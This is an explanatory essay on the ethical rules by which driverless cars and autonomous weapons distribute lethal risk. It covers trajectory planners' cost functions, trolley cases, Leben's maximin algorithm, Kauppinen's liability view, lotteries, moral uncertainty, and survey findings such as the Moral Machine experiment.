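# Ethical rules for life-and-death decisions made by autonomous vehicles and weapons

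## What is delegated when a machine can kill

An autonomous vehicle is one whose software does all the driving under stated conditions, with no human driver responsible at that moment. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Both kinds of machine are in use, and both can kill. The people who might be held responsible for such a death made their choices earlier, sometimes years earlier, when they wrote the software, approved it or switched it on, and they did not know who would be in danger. Much of the ethics of these machines concerns those choices, particularly the choice of a harm-distribution rule, which is any rule that settles who faces how much danger when not everyone can be kept safe.

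### How a driverless car picks its path

The software that matters most here is the trajectory planner, which generates possible paths many times a second and picks one to drive. It relies on sensing and prediction. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, combines cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The software uses these signals to identify what is nearby and estimate where each thing will go next. These estimates are uncertain, since a pedestrian at the kerb, for example, may wait or step out.

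*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes a simple version of what happens then. The planner takes a reference set of driving commands, makes a batch of random variations on it, and calculates the path each would produce over a short time. It discards every path on which it predicts a safety violation. It scores the remaining paths with a cost function, a formula that gives each path a number, and chooses the path with the lowest number. The car drives the first part of that path, and by then the planner has started again with new data. The batches can be large. *Waypoints Matter* (2026), a study of ways to generate the candidate paths, sets a budget of 4,000.

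A simple cost function might look like this:

cost of a path = (a × risk) + (b × seconds of delay) + (c × discomfort)

Risk here is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the severity of the harm. The weights a, b and c set how much the planner increases one bad thing to reduce another, and they cannot be derived from measurements of the road.

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist while a van approaches in the opposite lane. The figures below are invented and give risk per million such encounters, with severity on a scale from 0 to 1.

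| Path | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to people in vehicles | Total risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide, near the van | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 2.0 | none |
| Pass close to the cyclist | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 1.9 | none |
| Wait behind | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.2 | 15 seconds |

If the car is going to pass, a planner that minimises total risk will pass close to the cyclist. That doubles the danger to a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or other person not enclosed by a vehicle) in order to protect people inside vehicles. Waiting is by far the safest option for everyone. But if a unit of risk has a weight of 1 and discomfort is the same for every option, the planner will wait only when a second of delay has a weight below about 0.11, because at that weight a 15-second delay cancels the 1.7-unit reduction in risk. Somebody has to choose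 that weight or a procedure for setting it.

Few of these encounters end in a collision, but a fleet repeats them millions of times, and small differences in speed, gap and lane position add up to injuries for some people and not for others. Krügel and Uhl make this point in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), arguing that cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that a simple rule such as braking does not avoid the problem. It also matters whose risk the planner counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that going faster may mean keeping less distance from other vehicles, and criticises existing planning research for neglecting the differing perspectives of road users. A planner that counts only harm to its own vehicle also follows a rule for distributing harm, one that favours its own vehicle.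 In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) proposed a planner that aims to distribute risk fairly.

"Stop and ask when in doubt" is itself a rule that can burden other people, as a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than the staff could clear them, so cars stood at dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking while human drivers cut around them. Nobody was hurt, but other people bore the inconvenience and presumably a little of the danger.

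A car now on the road may have no short formula to inspect. In Waymo's cars, a trained model proposes trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks them against physical limits and traffic law. The model learns partly from rewards and penalties in simulation, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Another system, which Waymo calls the Critic, grades the driving on criteria ranging from safety and legality to how comfortable the braking feels. Such training still trades comfort and progress against danger, but the trade is harder to find because it is in the rewards and training data rather than in one line of code.

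### From detection to attack

An autonomous weapon follows similar steps. A sensor, such as a radar, heat camera or radio receiver, detects an object. Software classifies the object and compares it with a target profile, which describes what the weapon may attack. The profile might cover anything flying towards the weapon's ship above a certain speed, or the source of a certain type of radar signal. If the object fits the profile, the weapon tracks it, aims and fires.

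People can fix much of this beforehand. Designers write the target profile, or the means of loading one, and decide how close a match must be. A commander may limit the area, the hours and the number of attacks, and chooses when to activate the weapon. Activation leaves open which particular object the weapon will hit, and exactly when and where. The required closeness of match works much like a weight in a car's cost function. Loosening it lets fewer enemy missiles through but causes more mistaken attacks. The rules of war affect all these settings because they forbid attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Weapons differ from cars in that they are built to hit their targets, while a car that hits someone has failed at its task.

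Weapons that select their own targets are decades old. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy put on its ships in 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without a further command. The Israeli Harpy flies over an area until it picks up an enemy radar signal and then dives at the source. Both attack objects that fit a fairly simple profile, and neither looks for individual people. Some of the attack drones in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons under the definition above, because an operator picks the target and software only steers the drone over the last stretch.

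### Trolley cases and the is-ought gap

Philosophers already had a puzzle they could bring to the debate about driverless cars. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on the first and one man on the second. She compared him with a judge who can prevent a murderous riot only by having an innocent man framed and executed. Both choices exchange one life for five, and the puzzle is why steering the tram seems acceptable when framing the man does not. Judith Jarvis Thomson named this the trolley problem in 1976, and a large literature followed, with variants such as pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Here, a trolley case means an imagined choice between two certain outcomes, each of which kills someone.

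The transport researcher Noah Goodall argued in 2014 that automated vehicles would sometimes crash, and that some of the decisions leading up to a crash would have a moral component. The philosopher Patrick Lin supplied some of the best-known cases. In one, a car will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman unless it swerves into one of them. Lin also drew an early comparison with weapons, observing that a program that prefers to hit one kind of thing over another looks a lot like a targeting algorithm.

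Jason Millar's tunnel case, also from 2014, has been as influential. You are travelling in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road, trips and lies across the entrance. The car can go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. Because the passenger's life is at stake, Millar doubted that an engineer has the moral authority to decide on the passenger's behalf. The Open Roboethics Initiative put both questions to readers in a poll, and 64% said that the car should go straight and kill the child. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% chose lawmakers and 12% chose the designer or manufacturer.

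Lin defended trolley cases against the common complaint that they never happen on real roads. Lin argued that a thought experiment, like a laboratory experiment, simplifies a situation to isolate one factor, so its oddity is no objection. That seems right about the purpose of the cases, but they are less help to an engineer. A trolley case has two certain outcomes, while a car's planning software compares thousands of paths, nearly all of which will hurt nobody. Someone who has decided what the car should do in the tunnel case still does not know how many seconds it should wait behind a cyclist.

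Another difficulty is that facts alone do not entail a conclusion about what should be done, a point usually credited to David Hume and known as the is-ought gap. To conclude from the 64% in Millar's case that the car should go straight, we need a further premise, perhaps that cars should do what most people prefer, and that premise is itself about what should be done. Facts can matter a great deal to the choice of a rule, but only together with a claim about values, and a critic can fairly ask where that claim came from.

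People debating these machines often treat three questions as one: what rule the machine should follow, who may set that rule, and whether anyone should hand the choice to a machine at all. An answer to one does not settle the others. A carmaker might find the best possible rule for the tunnel case and still have no right to impose it on passengers. A parliament has a much better claim to set the rule but could choose a foolish one. Someone who accepts both the rule and parliament's authority to set it may still think it wrong for a weapon to apply any rule to a human being.

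### Driverless cars on the road in late 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, or about three instead of about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The smallest reduction was in rear-end crashes, at 48%.

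These figures come from the company itself, but outside research supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined the crash reports that operators filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's overall rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or the other operators because they do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which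 requires no mileage data and covers every operator that files reports, but cannot show how often any operator's vehicles crash.

The evidence is strong that one company's cars injure fewer people than the average driver does on the surface streets of a few American cities. But Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, none of the cities has much snow, and the totals pool many versions of the software. The average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the figures do not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. By Slotkin's figure, about 115 people die on American roads each day. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a crude estimate is one death per 76 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring three or four deaths, too few to distinguish a modest improvement from chance.

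The headline rates also don't show who bears the harm that remains, because they classify each crash by the worst injury to anyone in it, whether passenger or stranger. A fleet could injure far fewer people overall and still concentrate the remaining danger on cyclists. Waymo's figures give no sign of that, since injury crashes involving cyclists fell by 86%, slightly more than injury crashes in general, but a good total alone would not have ruled it out. Slotkin argues that people expect perfection from machines while tolerating carnage caused by humans, and that this double standard leads to more deaths by slowing the cars' adoption. The argument is hard to resist if only the number of people hurt matters, but whether anything else matters is a moral question that crash statistics cannot answer.

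There are five main positions on what could justify a rule for these machines. One is to derive the rule from a moral theory of what makes it right or wrong to expose people to harm. Another is to have machines do what the public, when asked, says they should do. Many engineers would rather treat the matter as a design problem, reducing risk and sharing out what remains through the planner's own calculations. Lawyers can argue that machines should obey traffic law and the law of war, which already govern whom people may endanger. The last position rejects the search for a rule, at least for some of these choices, on the ground that no one should delegate them to a machine.

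## Rules taken from moral theory

A rule for cars could be derived from any of several principles in moral theory, and these can require different maneuvers in the same emergency.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a driverless car carrying one passenger, and the car may not stop in time. Its planner can brake in its lane, swerve towards a cyclist, or hit a barrier. The figures below are invented, with severity on a scale where 1 is death.

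| Manoeuvre | Risk to the passenger | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the pedestrian | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Hit the barrier | 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Four simple rules, each preferring the lowest score, give three different answers.

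| Rule | Brake | Swerve | Barrier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 | Swerve |
| Risk to whoever faces the most | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.16 | Swerve |
| Severity of the worst possible injury | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Barrier |
| Total risk, with half weight for a pedestrian who crossed unlawfully | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | Brake |

Even if defenders of these rules agree on every figure in the first table, they disagree about whether harms to different people can be added together, whether a grave harm matters less when it is unlikely, and whether it matters how someone came to be in danger.

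### Minimising expected harm

The rule of lowest total risk gives equal weight to everyone's danger. The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for it from self-interest. If buyers can choose between a car that puts its occupants first and a car that minimises harm to everyone, the first kind is safer for the buyer, whatever other people buy. So buyers choose it, and everyone ends up in more danger than if all cars minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice produces a result that is worse for all of them. Even a selfish buyer therefore has reason to want a law requiring every car to minimise harm.

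Gogoll and Müller base their choice of rule on the fact that nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash. Someone who is equally likely to be the passenger, the cyclist or the pedestrian has an expected harm equal to one third of the total for all three. That is about 0.037 if the car swerves, 0.043 if it brakes and 0.053 if it hits the barrier, so this person should want the car to swerve. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi applied much the same reasoning to the distribution of goods in a whole society.

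The argument's weak point is its assumption that everyone is equally likely to be in any position. People know a good deal about how they travel, and someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a car has no selfish reason to accept the swerve. Asking that cyclist to reason as if any position were possible means asking for impartiality, which the argument was supposed to do without.

A defender of the rule can argue from the amount of harm instead of from self-interest. In a thousand such emergencies, swerving would cause 110 units of harm, braking 130 and hitting the barrier 160, where one unit is as bad as a death. Anyone who prefers another manoeuvre has to justify the extra harm to the people who suffer it.

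The best objection is to adding up harms. Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that will destroy a thousand people's parked cars. With enough cars, the total loss outweighs the arm, yet the driver should surely set off the slide. Kauppinen therefore counts a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the harms that compete with it. This excludes the parked cars, but someone has to decide which harms are comparable, and the decision can change the result. If the passenger's injury, with a severity of 0.20, is too slight to compete with injuries of 0.60 and 0.90, it is left out of the sum and the car should hit the barrier.

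### Maximin and Leben's algorithm

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who in that society they would be. He argued that they would be guided by maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result for any person is least bad. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) applies this reasoning to crashes.

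The algorithm starts with a list of the people in danger and the manoeuvres available to the car, and estimates each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre. It then finds the lowest probability for each manoeuvre and selects the manoeuvre with the highest one. If two manoeuvres tie, it sets the tied probabilities aside and compares the next lowest. If they tie on every probability, it chooses between them at random.

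Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, it will hit the pedestrians, and each will have a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger will have a 0.01 chance. In each case, the others have a 0.99 chance. The algorithm chooses the action with the higher minimum chance of survival, so the car brakes and hits all four pedestrians. About one of the five people can be expected to survive, compared with about four if the car had swerved. If the passenger's chance were 0.05 and each pedestrian's were 0.01, the algorithm would send the car into the wall.

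Leben has a reply to this apparent refutation. The algorithm is meant to yield decisions that one could justify to each person separately. If the car gave the passenger the worst prospect anyone faced, the passenger could ask why, and might not be satisfied to hear that other people gained more in total. Under the algorithm's choice, no pedestrian can complain of a prospect that bad.

The 2017 version could also ignore how many people would die. Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a car that will kill its passenger and four pedestrians if it continues, and only the passenger if it swerves. Swerving is better for four people and worse for nobody, yet Leben's algorithm would toss a coin, because it set aside all the tied figures at once and so treated five certain deaths the same as one. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, instead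 removes tied figures one at a time, a procedure called leximin. One death then cancels one death, the algorithm compares a second death with a survival, and the car swerves. This version still does not impose a grave harm on one person to spare many people smaller ones, but it does take into account how many people suffer equal harms.

The book also says the car should consider how likely a collision is and how much damage it would do. The software would estimate the damage to each person from factors such as relative speed, angle of impact and how much protection the person has. It would ignore social facts like occupation or religion. If a path had a harm value of 10 for the car's occupant and 80 for a cyclist, maximin would score it 80, the higher value, while a rule that adds up harm would score it 90. Leben predicts that, over millions of encounters, adding up harm would produce fewer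 collisions and maximin might produce fewer fatal ones.

In the three-manoeuvre example, Leben's rule selects the swerve, because the cyclist's 0.09 is lower than the pedestrian's 0.12 or the passenger's 0.16. Only a maximin rule based on severity alone selects the barrier. Such a rule cannot run a car, because every drive past a cyclist could end in the cyclist's death, and the rule would therefore forbid driving. This is so even if one accepts the argument that a slight injury heals, and that a passenger with a seat belt and an airbag should accept one, even a probable one, so that nobody outside risks being maimed.

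However, it is unclear how much of Rawls's argument still applies once probabilities are involved. As Keeling points out, Rawls called it "simply irrational" to propose maximin as a general rule for choices under risk, and defended it only under special conditions. The people choosing must have no idea how likely they are to occupy each position, they must be able to guarantee themselves an outcome good enough that they care little about getting more, and the alternatives must carry a risk of something far worse. In a crash, the software has estimates of who is in danger and how badly, the best guarantee may be a 5% chance of living, and a rule that minimises total harm need not be much worse for the worst-off person. Rawls was also asking about principles for a society's main institutions, whereas Leben's algorithm distributes danger in individual crashes.

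*Towards Just AI Systems*, an essay on fairness in algorithms, argues that applying maximin to each decision separately need not give the worst-off person the best overall result. In an invented example, Ann and Bo meet driverless cars twice. The first time, the car can expose each of them to 3 units of risk, or expose Bo to 4 and Ann to none. The second time, the options are the same, except that Ann would bear the 4 units and Bo none. Maximin picks the equal split both times, so each ends up with 6 units, whereas the unequal choices would have left each with 4.

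Keeling has two further objections that do not depend on Rawls. Suppose only the passenger is in danger, and the car can swerve left, which will certainly cause a lifelong debilitating injury, or right, which carries a 1% chance of death and a 99% chance of no injury. An algorithm that compares survival probabilities goes left, and would still go left if the chance of death were one in ten thousand. On the standard axioms of rational choice, a small enough chance of death is worth taking to avoid an otherwise certain disaster, and people who agree to surgery seem to reason this way. As Keeling suggests, Leben could avoid this objection by comparing each person's overall prospects instead of survival alone.

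No such adjustment helps with the other case, in which the car can either let its passenger die for certain or reduce the passenger's chance of death to 99% by inflicting lifelong injuries on twenty pedestrians. Maximin requires the injuries, and would still require them with two thousand pedestrians. Leben replies that such situations are unlikely, and that anyone would rather be an injured pedestrian than the dead passenger. Keeling accepts that preference but denies that it settles the matter, since nobody would remove a limb from every person on Earth to prevent one death. This objection seems decisive against maximin as a complete rule, because maximin lets one person's slightly better chance of survival outweigh lifelong injuries to any number of others. Adding up losses has the opposite problem in the rock slide case, where enough trivial losses outweigh a ruined arm.

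Adding and maximin also have an awkward consequence when a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet. Both rules can favour hitting the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to live. Leben answers that such choices are far too rare to make anyone stop wearing a helmet, which is surely right. Leben also denies that the car would be targeting the careful rider, because its software is designed only to find the fairest distribution. This is less convincing, because whatever the software was designed to do, the rider can still object to being hit for taking a precaution that the other rider didn't take.

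### Protecting people outside the danger

In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery". Whenever two or more patients would die for lack of organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. The scheme lowers everybody's chance of an early death, so the self-interested argument for minimising harm appears to support it, but most people recoil from it. The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White think it is wrong in the same way for a car to drive into a roadside café to spare the people on the road. They would let cars minimise harm among the people already involved in a crash, but not by drawing in uninvolved people.

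Two ways to tell who is uninvolved come from the early trolley literature. Foot observed that a doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of to one who needs the whole supply, but may not kill one patient to give five others his organs. Foot explained the difference by saying that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. On this approach, the uninvolved are those who would stay safe if the car took no action, and they have a right not to have the car steered into them. Thomson looked instead at what people could fairly expect. Thomson imagined workmen on a tram track who know the danger and get extra pay for it, and a picnicker on the other track whom the mayor has invited and assured of safety. The picnicker has the stronger claim to protection. On this approach, the uninvolved are those who never accepted the dangers of traffic, such as customers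 in a café.

The two approaches lead to different decisions about the cyclist. The cyclist would be safe if the car stayed in its lane, so Foot's distinction rules out the swerve. The car should then brake, since the figure for braking is 0.13 and the figure for the barrier is 0.16. But if involvement depends on the risks people have accepted, the cyclist counts as involved, having also chosen to ride in traffic. The swerve is then permissible, and at 0.11 it is the best option. Hübner and White leave the choice between the two approaches open.

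Someone who favours braking has to defend an extra 0.02 of risk. They can argue that the cyclist's safety belongs to the cyclist and should not be reduced to help other people who get into trouble. A practical advantage is that other road users can more easily anticipate a car that never swerves into occupied space. Many philosophers would object still more strongly to using a person as a means. A car that rammed another vehicle to stop its own slide would be using the people inside as a brake. The swerve towards the cyclist does not use the cyclist in this way, since it would protect the pedestrian just as well if the cyclist were not there.

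The main difficulty is defining "no action" for a trajectory planner, since staying in lane is a choice of path like any other. Foot thought that the driver of a runaway tram, who will kill somebody on either track, should steer towards fewer people, and a driverless car looks more like that driver than like a passer-by at a switch. The appeal to what people have accepted avoids this problem, but both approaches have difficulty with small risks. Every car driving along a street slightly endangers the people on the pavement. An absolute ban on endangering them would end driving, so the ban needs a threshold, which neither Foot's distinction nor Thomson's provides.

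### Responsibility for the danger

Kauppinen holds that the distribution of harm should depend on who created the danger. In one case, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work after lunch. In a second case, the three are marathon runners who followed misleading signs off the closed course. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the lone walker to spare the runners, but not to spare the students.

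The students are liable to harm, meaning that they have lost their usual moral protection against it through their own conduct. A person can be liable without deserving to suffer. According to Kauppinen, people are liable if they acted voluntarily, could have acted otherwise without an unreasonable burden, and were in a position to know that their actions might force a dangerous choice on someone. The runners are not liable because they could not have known this. Other things being equal, the driver should shift risk from people who are not liable to those who are, and should minimise harm when nobody is liable.

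Halving the pedestrian's weight is a crude way to quantify this, and it makes braking the best choice at 0.07. Braking remains the best choice for any weight below about 0.83. A defender of the discount will say that the pedestrian passed up a safe way to cross, while the cyclist had no part in what happened.

Crossing unlawfully does not make someone liable in Kauppinen's sense, though. The pedestrian may be a small child, be running from an attacker, or have trusted a faulty signal. A car can perhaps detect the unlawful crossing but not the reason for it, and Kauppinen doubts that this will change soon. Kauppinen takes this as a pro tanto reason, one that always counts but can be outweighed, to restrict automated driving where cars and people mix. The reason seems fairly weak when set against the fall in injuries that Waymo reports, and a human driver with a second to react cannot judge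 strangers' motives well either.

Kauppinen applies the test to passengers as well. A man keeps his driverless car well maintained, but a freak fault sends it off the road towards a woman sunbathing in a park, and the only alternative is a ravine. Kauppinen argues that the man is liable, if only slightly, because he chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew might endanger people, while the woman was only lying on the grass. The car should therefore head for the ravine. A human driver might be allowed to refuse that sacrifice, because morality gives people some room to favour their own lives, but a programmer is a third party and does not have that excuse. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had argued that the owner of a driverless car that crashes did nothing different from other owners and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that an unlucky owner is not to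 blame but is still liable.

If that is right, a blameless pedestrian would leave the passenger as the only liable person, with a surprising result. If the passenger's risk is then weighted below about 0.64, the car should hit the barrier, even though that option has the most total risk. If the pedestrian was also reckless and both people's risks count for half, braking is again the best option, at 0.065 against 0.08 for the barrier and 0.10 for the swerve. The theory does not specify how large either discount should be. The rule also lets only a human driver choose survival, so it treats someone who lets a safer machine drive more harshly than someone who drives. That should trouble anyone who thinks driverless cars prevent injuries.

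### Drawing lots

All the rules so far pick one manoeuvre and leave one person with most of the danger. Keeling considers letting chance decide. Suppose that if a car swerves left, Anne will certainly die and Bob has a 70% chance of survival, while if it swerves right, Anne has a 60% chance and Bob has 1%. Under maximin, the car goes right, because the worst-off person then has a 1% chance of survival instead of none. But the car could draw lots, with about a 46% chance of going left and a 54% chance of going right. Before the draw, Anne and Bob would each have a 32.6% chance of survival. Keeling calls this rule "greatest equal chances" and argues that anyone who cares most about the worst-off person should prefer it to Leben's algorithm.

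The same method works for the passenger, the cyclist and the pedestrian. If the car has a 35% chance of braking, a 47% chance of swerving and an 18% chance of hitting the barrier, each person's expected harm is about 0.042. No other lottery makes the largest individual expected harm smaller. The total rises only from 0.11 to 0.126, while the cyclist's share falls by more than half from the 0.09 they faced for the sake of the other two. A defender would say that the lottery shows equal concern for people who have equal claims but cannot all be kept safe.

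The equality lasts only until the draw, after which one person faces most of the danger. In about one case in six, the draw makes the car take the most harmful option. Other road users could not predict what the car would do. The planner would also have to draw once and keep to the result, or the car would switch back and forth between paths. The lottery adds little for people who are sometimes passengers, sometimes cyclists and sometimes pedestrians, because they already move between these roles in ordinary life. It does most for someone who is always in the same role, such as a person who never travels by car.

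### Confidence in several theories

A designer who has followed these arguments may reasonably still be unsure which theory is right. They could follow the theory that seems most likely. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim have argued instead for treating moral uncertainty more like other kinds of uncertainty. For each option, the designer multiplies how bad it is under each theory by their confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. They choose the option with the lowest total.

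Suppose the designer is 60% confident that only total risk matters, and 40% confident that a pedestrian who crossed unlawfully should count for half. Braking scores (0.6 × 0.13) + (0.4 × 0.07) = 0.106. Swerving scores 0.11 on both views, and the barrier 0.16. Braking has the lowest score, so the car should brake, even though the designer thinks swerving is more likely to be right. Braking is worse than swerving by 0.02 if only total risk matters, but better by 0.04 if responsibility matters, so it scores lower whenever the designer's confidence in the second view is above one third.

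The sum works because both views measure badness in the same units. Suppose instead that the designer is 90% confident in total risk and 10% confident in the rule that looks only at the severity of the worst injury. On the current figures, the barrier scores lowest at 0.164, against 0.177 for braking and 0.189 for swerving, so the choice depends on a rule the designer very much doubts. But severity and total risk are different quantities, with no set rate for converting one into the other. If the severity figures are divided by ten, swerving scores lowest, at 0.108. An absolute ban on steering towards bystanders is even harder to include. If breaking it counts as infinitely bad, the slightest confidence in the ban settles every case, and if it counts as finitely bad, the ban is no longer absolute.

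The designer would choose the exchange rate and set the levels of confidence, and both choices are moral judgements. A cyclist with different views could accept all the arithmetic and still ask why the designer's views should decide where the car goes.

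## What surveys of moral judgement have found

Designers could base a car's ethical rules on the views of the people who will share the road with it, rather than on their own. Researchers have asked millions of people how such a car should act, mostly using trolley cases. Respondents agree on some matters however researchers ask the question, but their answers on others depend heavily on which options they are given.

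### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), collected 39.61 million decisions through a public website from about 2.3 million visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw drawings of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car was certain to kill one group of one to five characters if it stayed on course, and another group if it swerved. Visitors could choose only between these two outcomes, and clicked on the one they preferred.

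Each session had thirteen of these dilemmas. Software generated one entirely at random and the other twelve to test six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. A dilemma about age, for instance, set younger characters against older ones. In all twelve, the software also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. These three attributes brought the total to nine, allowing about 26 million possible dilemmas.

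Someone who spares two children crossing legally, and so kills two old people crossing illegally, may care about age or about the law. The software set attributes other than age at random, so their effects even out over millions of dilemmas. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of age by subtracting the share of cases in which visitors spared the old from the share in which they spared the young. This difference, which statisticians call the average marginal component effect, was 0.49, meaning that visitors saved the younger group about 75 times in 100 and the older group about 25 times.

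Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally, and they also tended to spare women, fit people and people of higher status. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. Among characters who appeared alone, visitors most often spared a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

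These visitors were not a random sample. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% of the roughly 586,000 who gave personal details were women. To see how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the sex, age, income and education of the American population. Only the small effect for passengers and pedestrians changed direction or rank. No preference reversed between men and women, rich and poor, or conservatives and progressives. These checks are reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for other differences between people who choose to play an online game about fatal crashes and people who don't.

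Countries differed more than these groups did. The researchers repeatedly merged the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents according to how similar their nine effects were, which left three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people.

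Some of this variation correlates with countries' economic and legal conditions. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, and those in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. These patterns suggest that respondents were not just clicking at random. They also make the global averages harder to interpret, because a country's influence on the averages depends on how many of its people found the website, and the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

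### Approving of a car but not buying it

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged the crash as outside observers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) had already studied how people respond when they imagine themselves in the car. They ran six online surveys of American residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Respondents in another survey imagined riding with a relative. This made them less comfortable with the sacrifice, but they still rated its morality above the midpoint of the scale.

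But they did not want to buy such a car. On a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and the relative to minimise deaths. In a fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to own, but only 33 as a car for the respondents themselves to buy.

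Gogoll and Müller describe much the same situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and propose a law requiring every car to minimise harm. Respondents disliked that too. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint even when ten lives were at stake. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented if it kept people in human-driven cars for longer.

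That conclusion depends on how well stated intentions predict behaviour. Few respondents had probably ridden in a driverless car in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that these attitudes might not last. The questions were also about buying a car, whereas passengers in a driverless taxi buy only a ride and may well not choose a taxi by how well it would protect them in a crash.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

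Visitors to the Moral Machine who thought that cars should ignore a person's sex could not say so directly, because they had to choose who would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice had produced the apparent preference. They surveyed nearly representative samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, asking about one attribute at a time. About half had only the usual two options, and the others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

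Respondents given two options gave much the same answers as visitors to the Moral Machine. For example, 87.7% would save women and let men die. Among those given three options, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. About 80% said the same of children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

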